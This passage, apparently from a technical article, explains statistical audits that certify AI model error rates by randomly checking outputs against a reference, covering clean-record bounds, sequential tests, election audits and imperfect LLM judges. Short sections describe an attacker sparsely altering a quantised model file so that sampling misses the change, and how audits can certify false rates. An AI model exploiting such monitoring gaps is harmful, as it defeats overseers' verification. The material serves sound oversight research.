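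They compared their bounds with those of an earlier method that assumes independent trials. In 1,000 simulated experiments, each with 100,000 trials, a checking probability of 10% and 99% confidence, they certified the quality of pairs of entangled particles on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their bounds were tighter on average, especially at the quality levels that matter in practice. In one such case, the highest value that any amount of data could certify was 0.911. The earlier method's expected bound could not reach 0.901 with any number of trials, while the expected bound from estimation factors could approach 0.911 given enough trials.

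## How many reference calls a clean audit needs

The zero-detection certificate gives an upper bound on the number of violations, and this bound stays the same as the record grows. An auditor can therefore certify a rate by collecting outputs until the bound is a small enough share of them. How many outputs and checks he needs depends on p, η and the target rate α, the violation fraction he wants to rule out.

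### The cost formula

A clean record contains fewer than ln(1/η)/(−ln(1 − p)) violations. For this number to be at most αN, the record needs a length of

N ≥ ln(1/η) / (α · (−ln(1 − p))).

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to p. As with graded losses, p then cancels from the expected number of checks:

pN ≈ ln(1/η)/α.

To certify a rate of 1%, the running example needs 2.9957/(0.01 × 0.020203), or about 14,830 outputs, of which the auditor checks about 297. The example's other 5,170 outputs and 103 checks lower the certified rate from 1% to 0.74%.

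| Target rate α | Checks at 95% confidence | Checks at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 92 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,605 |
| 0.01% | 29,957 | 46,052 |

Greater confidence takes relatively few extra checks. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 takes 54% more checks, and reducing it from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million takes 4.6 times as many. Each tenfold reduction in the target error rate, however, takes ten times as many checks. To rule out an error rate of one in a billion, the auditor would need about 3 billion clean checks.

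The right target depends on how common the important cases are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that select documents for later review, for example in a lawsuit. A violation is a relevant document that the filter leaves out. If 1% of a collection is relevant, certifying that missed documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection guarantees only that the filter finds at least half of the relevant ones. To guarantee at least 95%, the auditor has to lower the target to 0.05%, which raises the number of checks from about 600 to about 6,000.

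### What a lower checking probability costs

Since p cancels from the number of checks, an auditor might choose a very low p to spread his calls over a long period. He then waits longer for the certificate, and more violations can pass in the meantime. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the figures are:

| p | Accepted outputs needed | Expected checks | Limit on V | Average violations up to the first detection |
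|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,340 | 269 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 14,830 | 297 | 148 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 149,600 | 299 | 1,496 | 500 |

A system that accepts 1,000 outputs a day would qualify for its certificate after 15 days at p = 0.02 and after 150 days at p = 0.002. The last column, 1/p, is the average number of violations up to and including the first one detected, because each violation has a chance p of being checked. It assumes that violations keep arriving. If an update breaks a model so that half its outputs are violations, the first detection comes after about 100 outputs at p = 0.02 and about 1,000 at p = 0.002.

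The number of checks also varies by chance. For 14,830 outputs at p = 0.02, its standard deviation is 17, so an auditor who wants a 95% chance of reaching the target needs a budget of about 325 calls. If the budget runs out before he reaches the target, he has to close the record there, but he can still certify the limit it has reached.

### The whole bill

Many systems also send every output they refuse to the reference. Kang and colleagues give the expected number of calls over a fixed period as

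E[Q] + p · E[N],

where Q is the number of refused outputs. Suppose the system in the running example refuses one output in ten. By the time it has accepted 14,830, it has refused about 1,650, and the expected bill is 1,650 + 297 = 1,947 calls. Most of this is the cost of running the system, which the operator would pay without an audit.

The calls on refused outputs can't replace any of the 297 checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly prove that, for their filters, labeling every selected document can't support any useful limit on how many relevant documents were left out, so the auditor has to sample the unselected documents too.

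Developing the system also takes reference calls. In a test on a simulated oscillator, Kang and colleagues compared two rules for deciding when to call the reference. The rule with fewer violations used 2,353 calls, 16% more than the other rule's 2,031. The two rules also shared 1,015 development calls. Adding these to each rule's count gives totals of 3,368 and 3,046 and reduces the difference to 11%.

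How much work a reference call takes depends on the field. Kang and colleagues used 3,258 CPU hours for 64 reference calculations, or about 51 hours each, on a 474-atom cell where lithium meets a battery electrolyte. Generating the four simulated trajectories and running the machine-learned models during development together took only 35 hours. At that rate of 51 CPU hours per call, a 1% target at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 CPU hours, and a 0.01% target about 1.5 million.

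### Certifying a short simulation

Checks can account for most of the added computation when a record is short. In the water simulation described earlier, the policy that had no violations sent 75 of the 302 configurations to the reference and accepted the model's forces for the other 227. A user without the complete reference results would have needed checks to certify this record.

With p = 0.05, he would have made about 11 additional calls. If they had found no violations, he could have certified that there were at most 58, or 25.6% of the accepted forces. To certify a rate below 5%, he has to rule out 12 or more violations among the 227. The probability that the checks miss all 12 is (1 − p)^12, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.22. He would therefore have needed about 50 checks, raising the total from 75 calls to 125, or from 25% of the configurations to 41%. This estimate treats the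 refusals as fixed, but the committee could learn from the extra results and might refuse fewer configurations.

A longer simulation needs fewer checks per step. If this one had been ten times as long with the same refusal rate, about 59 checks would have been enough for the 5% target, on top of 750 calls for refused configurations. The checks would then have added 8% to the number of reference calls instead of 67%.

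Some records are too short to certify anything. Kang and colleagues also ran 36 water simulations of 50 steps each, using forces from a machine-learned model, and checked each accepted force with probability 10%. For every run with any accepted forces, the upper limit was 100%, even when none of the forces was a violation. At that probability, 50 accepted outputs produce only about five checks, far fewer than the 60 needed to rule out a 5% violation fraction. The outputs need not come from the same run, so an auditor who decides beforehand to treat many short runs as one record can certify their combined violation fraction, though a single run could still have a much higher one.

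### Why no valid audit needs many fewer checks

An adaptive procedure might use earlier results to choose which output to check next and when to stop. It could save very few reference calls on a clean record unless the auditor knows something about where violations occur.

Take any audit that certifies "the model's violation probability θ is below α" whenever the checks keep coming back clean, and let n be the number of clean checks it needs. As long as every result is clean, the results give the auditor nothing to react to, so n can depend only on random choices of his own. Now apply the same audit to a model with θ = α, whose violations are independent and leave no visible trace. This model passes n checks with probability (1 − α)^n, and the auditor then issues a false certificate. To keep this probability at or below η, he needs

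n ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − α)).

If the auditor chooses n at random, the average of (1 − α)^n must be at most η. Because (1 − α)^n is convex in n, Jensen's inequality implies that its average is at least (1 − α)^E[n], where E[n] is the expected number of checks. So E[n] has the same lower limit as a fixed n. For α = 1% and η = 5%, that limit is 298.1, compared with 299.6 from the approximation ln(1/η)/α.

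*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general form of this result, called the zero-path lower bound. It covers evaluations of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones. An evaluator starts the agent at each milestone, and the record is clean if the agent fails every time. For one milestone and one attempt, the bound reduces to the formula above. A plan that fixes the number of tests at each milestone in advance comes within k tests of the minimum, where k is the number of milestones. With one milestone, a better plan would therefore save less than one test.

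The bound required a direct proof because a standard result on how many samples a sequential test needs doesn't cover this case. That result assumes that any outcome possible under one hypothesis is also possible under the other, but a perfect model can never produce a violation.

### Using knowledge to reduce the number of checks

An auditor needs fewer checks if he reliably knows how violations arise. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failures on the complete task would put an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of success in one run, at 97.5% confidence. Because a model has to pass all four milestones in succession, ten failures at each one lower this bound to about 1 in 16,600.

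This much lower limit is valid only if the success rates measured at the milestones don't depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a hidden factor decides whether the agent passes every milestone or none. Its chance of completing the task is then as high as its chance of passing a single milestone, and multiplying the four rates gives a number that is far too low. The tests can't reveal this because they start the agent separately at each milestone.

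Proof can also replace some of the sampling. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine random tests with a solver, a program that can prove that a condition holds for every input in a region. In their example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the total. One solver call proves that the monitor never fails on smaller inputs, so the tester samples only from the remaining region, where each test is worth 176 tests on ordinary inputs. By the formula for clean checks, 16 clean tests there can rule out an overall failure rate of 0.1%, compared with 2,995 on ordinary inputs.

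To use this method, the tester needs to know how likely each input is, and the solver must be able to analyze the program. An auditor of a finished record needs only the proofs. Suppose a formal check proves that 18,000 of the 20,000 outputs in the running example are correct. If 1% of all the outputs were violations, all 200 would be among the other 2,000, making up 10% of them. To rule this out, the auditor needs about 30 random checks of those 2,000 outputs, instead of 300 checks of the full record. Outputs that look safe but haven't been proven correct still have to be included in the random sampling.

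### Finite batches

If a batch is complete before the audit starts and nobody can change it, the auditor doesn't need a separate coin for each output. He can draw exactly n different outputs, each set of n being equally likely. If the batch contains m violations, he misses them all with probability

P(no detection) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the samples that avoid every violation and the denominator counts all possible samples. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability.

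Suppose a batch contains 1,000 outputs and the auditor wants to rule out ten or more violations with 95% confidence. If there are ten, the probability that random checks miss them all is 5.05% with 257 checks and 4.98% with 258. If all 258 checks are clean, the auditor can therefore certify that the batch contains at most nine violations. Ruling out a 1% violation probability for the model itself takes 299 checks; the batch needs fewer because the checks cover about a quarter of it. Checking each output independently with probability 0.259 would take about the same number of calls on average, but the number would vary with a standard deviation of 14 instead of being fixed in advance.

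The lower-bound argument also works for a finite batch. If ten violations lie at random positions, the chance of missing them all is again convex in n, so no valid audit that certifies every clean batch can average fewer than about 258 checks. In the running example, 297 checks are enough, one fewer than the lower limit for θ, because the certificate also covers a finished record.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of checks has to grow in proportion to N/m for their filters too, where N is the number of excluded documents and m is the number of missed ones to rule out. This holds even if the auditor chooses documents adaptively and also labels everything the filter selected. To certify that a batch contains no violations, an auditor has to rule out m = 1. A single violation escapes n random checks with probability 1 − n/N, so 95% confidence requires checking 95% of the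 batch, or 19,000 of 20,000 outputs.

### The cost of finding sparse faults

An attacker can make faults very sparse on purpose. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem for language models that people download and run on their own computers. The developer often signs the original model file, but users usually run a quantised version, in which a third party has stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The developer's signature doesn't show whether the third party also altered the model.

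A verifier could draw random units of the quantised file, recompute them from the original weights and compare the results. In Liu and Tsai's calculation, a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million such units, and an attacker has altered 100 of them. The chance that k random units miss all 100 is at most e^(−km/N), with m = 100 and N = 27 million. Setting this equal to 5% gives

k = (N/m) · ln 20 ≈ 270,000 × 3.0 ≈ 810,000 units.

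The verifier would have to recompute 3% of the file to find an alteration of fewer than four units in a million. Liu and Tsai also show that no sample smaller than about 260,000 units could reach 95%. If the attacker altered only one unit, the verifier would have to recompute 95% of the file, or more than 25 million units.

Liu and Tsai edited a single row of the table that represents words as numbers in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the edit changed the model's next word in two of three test prompts. Because such small alterations can matter, they recommend recomputing the whole file when honest recomputations give identical bytes. Sampling would save only part of the work, since the verifier would still have to download all 14 GB of the original weights to check a sample against the signed original.

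## What happens when a good model fails a zero-detection audit

The audit with the fewest checks allows no detected violations, so a single one ends it. A model whose error rate is well within the target can still produce one. The error allowance η doesn't limit the chance of such a false rejection, only the chance of a false certificate.

### How often good models fail

For a target rate α of 1% and an η of 5%, the auditor needs 299 clean checks. If each check reveals a violation with probability θ, independently of the others, the model passes with probability (1 − θ)^299. An auditor who stops at the first detection makes fewer checks. The k-th check takes place only if the k − 1 before it were clean, which has probability (1 − θ)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities over all n planned checks gives the expected number:

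(1 − (1 − θ)^n)/θ.

| True rate θ | Chance of passing | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 295 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 259 |
| 0.3% | 41% | 198 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 155 |
| 1% | 5% | 95 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 50 |

A model whose error rate is a third of the target is more likely to fail than to pass. The chance of passing is close to η^(θ/α), so it depends on the ratio of the model's error rate to the target. To pass nine times out of ten, a model needs an error rate of about 1/28 of the target.

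Random draws on a finished record give almost the same numbers. At p = 0.02, the auditor needs about 14,830 accepted outputs to certify an error rate of at most 1%. If 74 of them (0.5%) are violations, there is a 22% chance that the checks miss them all.

### Starting again

An operator whose model has failed may want to repeat the audit until it passes. A model at exactly the target rate passes one attempt in twenty, so it passes at least one of 14 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. An operator who keeps trying will eventually get a certificate, after about 1,900 checks on average. A customer who sees only the last 299 checks can't tell this model from a good one.

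Auditing several models at once and keeping the best has the same effect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) compared four candidate versions of each update to a language model on the same data, so it gave each candidate a quarter of the error allowance.

The same division works for repeated attempts if the auditor fixes their number beforehand. Two attempts at 2.5% each need 368 clean checks per attempt. A model with an error rate of 0.3% then has a 55% chance of passing at least one, compared with 41% for a single attempt at 5%. The two-attempt audit of this model takes about 372 checks on average. With three attempts of 408 checks each, the model's chance of passing at least one rises to 65%.

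An auditor who doesn't want to limit the attempts can give attempt k the share 6η/(π²k²), since these shares add up to η. Usama and Qadir use this division for an open-ended series of updates. In the example, the first attempt needs 348 clean checks, the second 486 and the tenth 806.

Alternatively, the operator can correct the fault and the auditor can certify a new period with its own stated allowance. This certificate covers only outputs accepted after the correction. The 5% applies to each period, so twenty periods can produce one false certificate on average, and the auditor should publish the failed periods along with the successful ones. He also needs fresh outputs, because if the developers used the earlier checks to retrain the model, its results on those outputs are no longer independent evidence.

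### Permitting a few detections

The auditor can also decide beforehand to accept up to d detections. He then needs the smallest n for which a model at the target rate would produce d or fewer violations with probability at most η. For a 1% target and a 5% allowance, the plans compare like this:

| Detections permitted | Checks needed | Passes at θ = 0.1% | at 0.3% | at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
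| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 80% | 46% |

Industrial inspectors have long used such plans. *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans* (Grubbs, 1949) provides tables for choosing the sample size together with the acceptance number, which is the number of defects to permit.

Permitting one detection removes most of the false rejections for a model whose error rate is a tenth of the target. For a model at half the target rate, the auditor needs far more checks. To give that model a 90% chance of passing, the auditor has to permit 17 detections in about 2,550 checks.

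### Wald's sequential test

A plan for 773 checks is wasteful if the first 500 are clean. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, decides after every check whether to certify, reject or continue. The auditor names two rates in advance, the target of 1% and a lower rate that he would like to accept, for example 0.3%. He then keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better the lower rate explains the results:

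- A clean check multiplies the ratio by 0.997/0.99, or 1.0071.
- A detected violation multiplies it by 0.003/0.01, or 0.3.

The auditor certifies the model when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/10. If the true rate is 1%, the ratio is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.3%, the inverse of the ratio is a test martingale, so he rejects the model with probability at most 10%.

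In practice the auditor only has to count checks and violations. He certifies the model after 426 checks if he finds no violations, and each violation adds about 171 checks to the number required. He rejects the model if he finds three violations within the first 185 checks, or four within the first 356.

A model with a rate of 0.3% passes this test about 94% of the time, and the test takes about 770 checks on average. A fixed plan with nearly the same chance of passing permits six detections and takes 1,182 checks. At a rate of 0.1%, the model almost always passes, after about 510 checks. At 0.5%, it passes about two-thirds of the time, but the test takes about 1,000 checks because the evidence doesn't strongly favour either rate.

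The zero-detection audit is the version of this test in which the lower rate is zero. A clean check then multiplies the ratio by 1/0.99, and a detection multiplies it by zero. On a perfect model, the audit takes 127 fewer checks than the test for 0.3%. It also rejects bad models sooner. At a true rate of 1%, it takes 95 checks on average, compared with roughly 500 for the test for 0.3%.

If the checks are selected by random draws, a ratio of 20 also certifies that the violation fraction R in the finished record is below 1%, even when the outputs depend on each other. The argument is the same as for weighted losses with a constant stake, because the two multipliers never change. But the chances of passing and the average numbers of checks are calculated assuming independent violations at a constant rate.

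### Certifying a model whose error rate is unknown

Usama and Qadir measured the disadvantage of leaving both the error rate and the tolerance unspecified. Before an update, the developer declares which inputs it is meant to affect. The auditor then compares the old and new models on all other inputs and counts each changed decision as a violation. The old model is the reference, so nobody has to label the data.

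For a tolerance of 2% and an error allowance of 5%, no valid test can certify a perfectly contained update with fewer than 149 samples, which is also what a zero-detection audit needs. The main certificate in the study needed 451. It averages over all possible error rates with equal weight, and its upper limit after t clean samples is at most

ln((t + 1)/η)/t.

A zero-detection audit has only ln(1/η), about 3.0, in the numerator. The certificate adds ln(t + 1), which is 6.1 at t = 451, so it needs about three times as many samples.

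The extra samples give a limit that holds for every tolerance at once and stays valid after detections. If the developer can't certify 2%, he can still certify 3% from the same data. Usama and Qadir also tried a version of Wald's test that fixes the tolerance at 2% but spreads the gambler's initial dollar over ten possible error rates, with half of it on zero. This test needed 172 clean samples, 23 more than the minimum. So allowing for detections took 23 of the extra samples, and not fixing the tolerance in advance took the other 279.

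They simulated 2,000 audits at each error rate, with a look at the evidence after every five samples and a limit of 20,000. The table adds the chance of passing a zero-detection audit of 149 checks:

| True rate | Passes zero-detection audit | Median samples, tolerance left open | Median samples, tolerance fixed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 47% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 22% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
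| 1.5% | 11% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

Both tests certified every simulated update with an error rate of up to 1%. At 1.5%, they certified 91% and 99% within the limit of 20,000 samples, and the medians include only the updates that were certified. At exactly 2%, where every certificate is false, the open version certified 0.05% of the updates and the fixed version certified 3.3%. An auditor who recalculated an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit every five samples would have certified 33% of them.

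A better test couldn't eliminate most of the extra samples needed at the higher error rates. Usama and Qadir prove a lower bound on the average number of samples, and it grows as the true error rate approaches the tolerance. At a true rate of 1%, the bound is about 960 samples for a test that almost always certifies the update, more than six times the minimum for an update with no errors.

Their real updates show the same increase. They trained two versions of a medical update to preserve the old model's decisions elsewhere. With a tolerance of 5%, the version that changed 1.4% of those other decisions needed 650 samples to pass, and the version that changed 3.3% needed 2,950. An update without this training changed 9.9% and could not pass.

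### Returning to full inspection

A factory with a continuous production line needs to know what to do with the next item after it finds a defect. Harold Dodge published a plan for this in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out in two steps:

1. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are correct.
2. He then checks each item with probability p. When he finds a defect, he goes back to step 1.

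He replaces every defect he finds. If the process has a constant error rate θ, the long-run share of items he checks is

p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^i).

Multiplying θ by the unchecked share gives the fraction of violations in what customers receive. This fraction has a maximum, because a worse process spends more time under full inspection. For p = 0.02 and i = 212, the maximum is 1%, and it occurs at an error rate of about 1.5%. For 20,000 outputs of a model, this version of the plan would cost:

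| True rate θ | Expected reference calls | Violations among delivered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 490 | 0.10% |
| 0.3% | 740 | 0.29% |
| 0.5% | 1,120 | 0.47% |
| 1% | 2,930 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 11,930 | 0.81% |

A good model requires few calls beyond the 400 in the running example, and a detection leads only to a period of full checking. But during that period, the system can't use an output until the reference has confirmed or replaced it.

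The 1% limit applies to the long-run average, so it doesn't certify a particular record. It also depends on a stable error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without stability, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives it as (1/p − 1)/(1/p + i), which is 18.7% here. The worst case is a process that makes no errors under full inspection and only errors under sampling. Each cycle then has 212 correct items followed by an average of 50 defective ones. The inspector finds only the last defective item, so on average 49 of every 262 delivered items are defective.

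Hryniewicz reports that critics consider this case hardly realistic, since it needs an "evil demon" who adjusts the errors to the state of the inspection. He prefers Hillier's 1964 measure for a process that suddenly gets worse. By Hillier's formula, even a jump to an error rate of 100% adds only about 46 undetected violations to the number that the 1% limit allows. Holding the limit to 1% against the demon would take many more checks, because i would have to be 4,850 and the inspector would then check 72% of the items from a process with an error rate of only 0.1%.

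Dodge's plan also reacts strongly to isolated errors. In a 1951 variant by Dodge and Torrey, the inspector continues sampling after a defect and returns to full inspection only if another follows within the next k sampled items. With k = i = 212, this lowers the share of items checked at a true rate of 0.3% from 3.7% to 2.6%, but raises the maximum fraction of delivered defects from 1% to about 1.2%. An auditor who also wants a certificate can apply the λ certificate to outputs from the sampling phases, because it remains valid when detections change what happens next.

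### Election audits

Election officials can't reject a result because they found one misread ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. The risk limit is the largest chance they accept of confirming a wrong outcome. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) describes the usual sequence, in which officials stop if the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough and otherwise inspect more ballots, if necessary until they have counted all of them by hand. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) gives the example of enlarging the sample by 30% at each stage.

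*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that a method can't limit the risk unless it has a built-in route to a full count, because finding discrepancies does not by itself correct a wrong outcome. It also proposes a very simple valid audit, which counts each race in full with a fixed probability, whatever the sample shows. However, this audit sends correct results to a full count as often as wrong ones. With this rule alone, a risk limit of 5% would require a full count of 95% of races.

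Colorado has used risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017. For a primary with a 3% risk limit, the Colorado Secretary of State estimated that officials would need to check 195 ballots for a margin of 3.74%, 95 for 7.68% and 35 for 21.03%. Each count is about 7.3 divided by the margin. The formula for an audit that finds no errors gives nearly the same result. One misread ballot can shift the margin by two votes, so a wrong outcome requires an error rate of at least half the margin. Ruling out that rate takes 2 × ln(1/0.03) ballots, or about 7.0, divided by the margin.

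A wide margin therefore shortens the audit. In Larimer County, officials checked 131 of 458,224 ballot cards after the 2024 general election and found no discrepancy in the audited contests, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024). By the textbook formula, 131 clean checks limit the share of misread cards to 2.6% at 97% confidence. That limit would be a poor certificate for most models, but it was enough here because reversing the race for county clerk would have required errors on at least 3.6% of the cards.

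When discrepancies occur, Colorado's rules require the audit to continue until it meets the risk limit or ends in a full hand count, as Verified Voting explains. Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt were among the counties that needed a second round in 2022, and Colorado Public Radio (2022) reported that small discrepancies are common and usually come from human error during the audit. Counties plan for second rounds, and Boulder County (2026) had one on its timetable a week before its first round began. The county didn't need it, since *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports no discrepancies in the 289 ballots assigned to the county.

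Georgia's 2024 audit would have failed under a zero-detection rule. Officials recounted 442 batches of ballots by hand, and 61 differed from the original totals. The audit still confirmed the presidential result at a 5% risk limit, as Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports. The differences were small, and the audit's outcome depended on whether errors of that size could have changed the winner.

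In an election audit, comparing whole batches requires much more counting than comparing single ballots. Officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) calculates that a method based on individual cards would have required about 1,300. An auditor of a model should likewise check single outputs rather than whole sessions where possible.

He can also copy the escalation if the record is complete and the reference can process all of it. He starts with a sequential test, continues it after detections, and checks every output if the test doesn't certify the record. In the running example, this takes at most 20,000 calls, and if he makes all of them, he knows V exactly.

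### Choosing a plan

The best audit plan depends on the model's true error rate, which the auditor doesn't know. *COBRA* (Spertus, 2023) makes the same point about election audits, where the most efficient bets depend on the true rate of errors in the machine records. A pilot or an earlier audit can provide an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the auditor makes more checks than necessary or rejects a good model more often, but the certificate remains valid.

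He also needs to estimate what a false rejection would cost, for example in delay, retraining or a second audit, and express it in reference calls. For a 1% target and a 5% allowance, the zero-detection audit and the sequential test with a lower rate of 0.3% compare like this:

| Expected rate θ | Zero-detection audit: checks, false rejections | Sequential test: checks, false rejections | Choose the sequential test if a false rejection costs more than |
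|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 295, 3% | 433, almost none | about 4,700 calls |
| 0.1% | 259, 26% | 513, about 0.1% | about 1,000 calls |
| 0.3% | 198, 59% | 770, about 6% | about 1,100 calls |

The last column is the number of additional checks divided by the reduction in the chance of a false rejection. This leads to the following rule:

- If the auditor expects a rate near a hundredth of the target or lower, he should demand a clean record, unless a false rejection would be very expensive.
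- If he expects between a tenth and a third of the target, he should use the sequential test when a false rejection costs more than about 1,000 calls. A plan with a fixed number of permitted detections is a simpler substitute when he has to book the reference in advance.
- If he has no estimate, or wants to leave the tolerance open, he should use a certificate that adapts to the rate and budget for about three times the minimum number of checks.
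- If he expects more than half the target, any certificate will be expensive, and improving the model first will usually cost less. If the system has to keep running meanwhile, Dodge's plan limits the errors that reach users, as long as the error rate is fairly stable.
- If he can't reject the record at all, he should plan from the start to escalate to a full check.

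## When the reference is wrong or gives no answer

The calculations so far assume that the reference always gives a correct answer about whether an output is a violation. But a human expert can overlook an error, a stronger model can be wrong, and a physical calculation can stop without a result. The checking probability p then overstates the chance of detecting a violation.

### A reference that misses violations

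Suppose the reference's sensitivity, the probability that it recognises a violation it receives, is at least s for each violation, whatever has happened earlier in the record. A violation is then found only if the coin selects it and the reference recognises it, which has probability at least p·s.

The original proof needs only one change. When a violation escapes, the capital of the gambler who stakes everything grows by the factor 1/(1 − p·s). If the reference is better than s, his odds are slightly unfavourable and he is less likely to reach the threshold, so the limit still holds. While D = 0, it is

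V < ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − p·s)).

With p = η = 0.05, a sensitivity of s = 0.8 raises the limit from 58 violations to 73. In the running example, the limit rises from 148 to 185 at s = 0.8 and to 298 at s = 0.5. Certifying a 1% target takes about 375 checks at s = 0.8, compared with 300 for a perfect reference. For the certificate that remains valid after detections, p·s likewise replaces p in the formula for c. With λ = ln 2 and three detections, its limit rises from 504 to 631 at s = 0.8.

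### Why an average sensitivity is not enough

Suppose a model makes five kinds of error equally often. The reference always recognises four of them and never the fifth, so its average sensitivity is 0.8. As long as the five kinds keep occurring equally often and in an unpredictable order, each new violation has an 80% chance of being recognisable, and the limit of 185 is valid.

Now the developers retrain the model on the violations the checks found. The four recognisable kinds disappear, and the next 20,000 outputs contain 200 violations of the fifth kind. No check can find any of these, so the auditor is certain to certify "at most 185", which is false. Retraining on detected errors makes a false certificate more likely, because it removes the errors that the reference can recognise and leaves the others.

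More checks don't help, and neither does repeating each call if the reference always gives the same answer. The auditor can still certify that there are at most 148 violations of the kinds the reference recognises, but he needs another reference for the fifth kind.

### False alarms

A reference can also report a violation where there is none. In a zero-detection audit, one false alarm voids the certificate. A false alarm can't make a certificate unsafe, because it takes away the gambler's capital without adding to V, but it can make a certificate very hard to get. If the reference raises a false alarm on 0.5% of correct outputs, a perfect model completes the running example without an alarm only about 13.5% of the time.

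In the certificate that remains valid after detections, each false alarm raises the limit by as much as a real detection does, about 69 violations for λ = ln 2. False alarms continue as the record grows, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit for a perfect model settles near 0.69% of the record, however long the auditor continues.

He will therefore want to re-examine alarms, but rechecking only the alarms can bias the count, because it can lower D and never raise it. Suppose he repeats the call twice after each alarm and dismisses the alarm if either repeat finds no violation. If the calls err independently and each recognises a violation with probability 0.8, all three recognise a real violation with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The correct limit is then 291. If he still certifies 185, he will issue a false certificate for a record with 186 violations about 15% of the time.

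To avoid this, he fixes the rule for re-examination before the audit, applies it to every alarm and includes its mistakes in s. If an expert confirms 95% of the real violations among the alarms, the combined sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the limit is 195. The expert should also receive some unflagged outputs, without being told which outputs were flagged, so that he doesn't learn to expect a false alarm. An alarm counts as a detection until the expert has decided.

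### Measuring the sensitivity

The auditor can estimate s by giving the reference violations that he already knows about. He then needs a lower limit for s, and the chance that this limit is wrong has to come out of η. Suppose he reserves 1% for the sensitivity and 4% for the bound on V. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the lower limit for s, and the running example has these limits when no check finds a violation:

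| Known violations | Recognised | Lower limit for s | Limit on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 79.4% | 201 |
| 100 | 80 | 69.1% | 231 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5% | 166 |

Finding suitable cases is harder than doing this calculation. If 0.5% of outputs are violations, an expert has to label about 20,000 outputs to find 100 violations. Planting errors takes far less work, but planted errors may be easier to recognise than the model's own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such estimates assume the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers at the same rates in the known cases as in the real ones, although the share of correct answers may differ. The retrained model with only the fifth kind of error breaks this assumption.

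### Certifying a language model with an imperfect judge

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow. The raw grades can understate or overstate the graded model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its grades would imply an accuracy of 87% for a model that is right 95% of the time, and 36% for a model that is right 10% of the time.

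Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that corrects for both types of error. It uses a small set of outputs with human labels and a much larger set with labels from the judge. The judge also labels the small set, which gives estimates of s and of f, the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. If the model's violation probability equals the target α, the judge should flag the fraction

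α′ = f + (s − f)·α.

The test certifies the model if the judge flags less than this in the large set, by a margin that covers chance variation in that set and the uncertainty in both estimates.

One of their simulated settings has a target of 25%, an error allowance of 5%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and 25 of the human-labelled outputs are violations, then α′ is 27.5%. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 23.8% of outputs, which corresponds to an estimated violation rate of 20.9%. If the auditor knew s and f exactly, an estimated violation rate of 24.2% would be low enough. With the 100 human labels alone, he would need an observed rate of at most 17.9%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate s and f the "Oracle Gap", and they prove that their test always has it.

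They also derived when the judge is worth using. For large samples and a true violation probability θ, the judge-based test is less likely to reject a good model than direct human checking exactly when

(s − f)² · θ(1 − θ) > α²·s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − θ).

The left side divided by the right side shows roughly how many directly used human labels each calibration label is worth:

| Target α | True rate θ | s | f | 100 calibration labels are worth |
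|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 95% | 5% | about 200 direct labels |
| 25% | 15% | 90% | 10% | about 84 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 95% | 5% | about 5 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 95% | 0.1% | about 105 |

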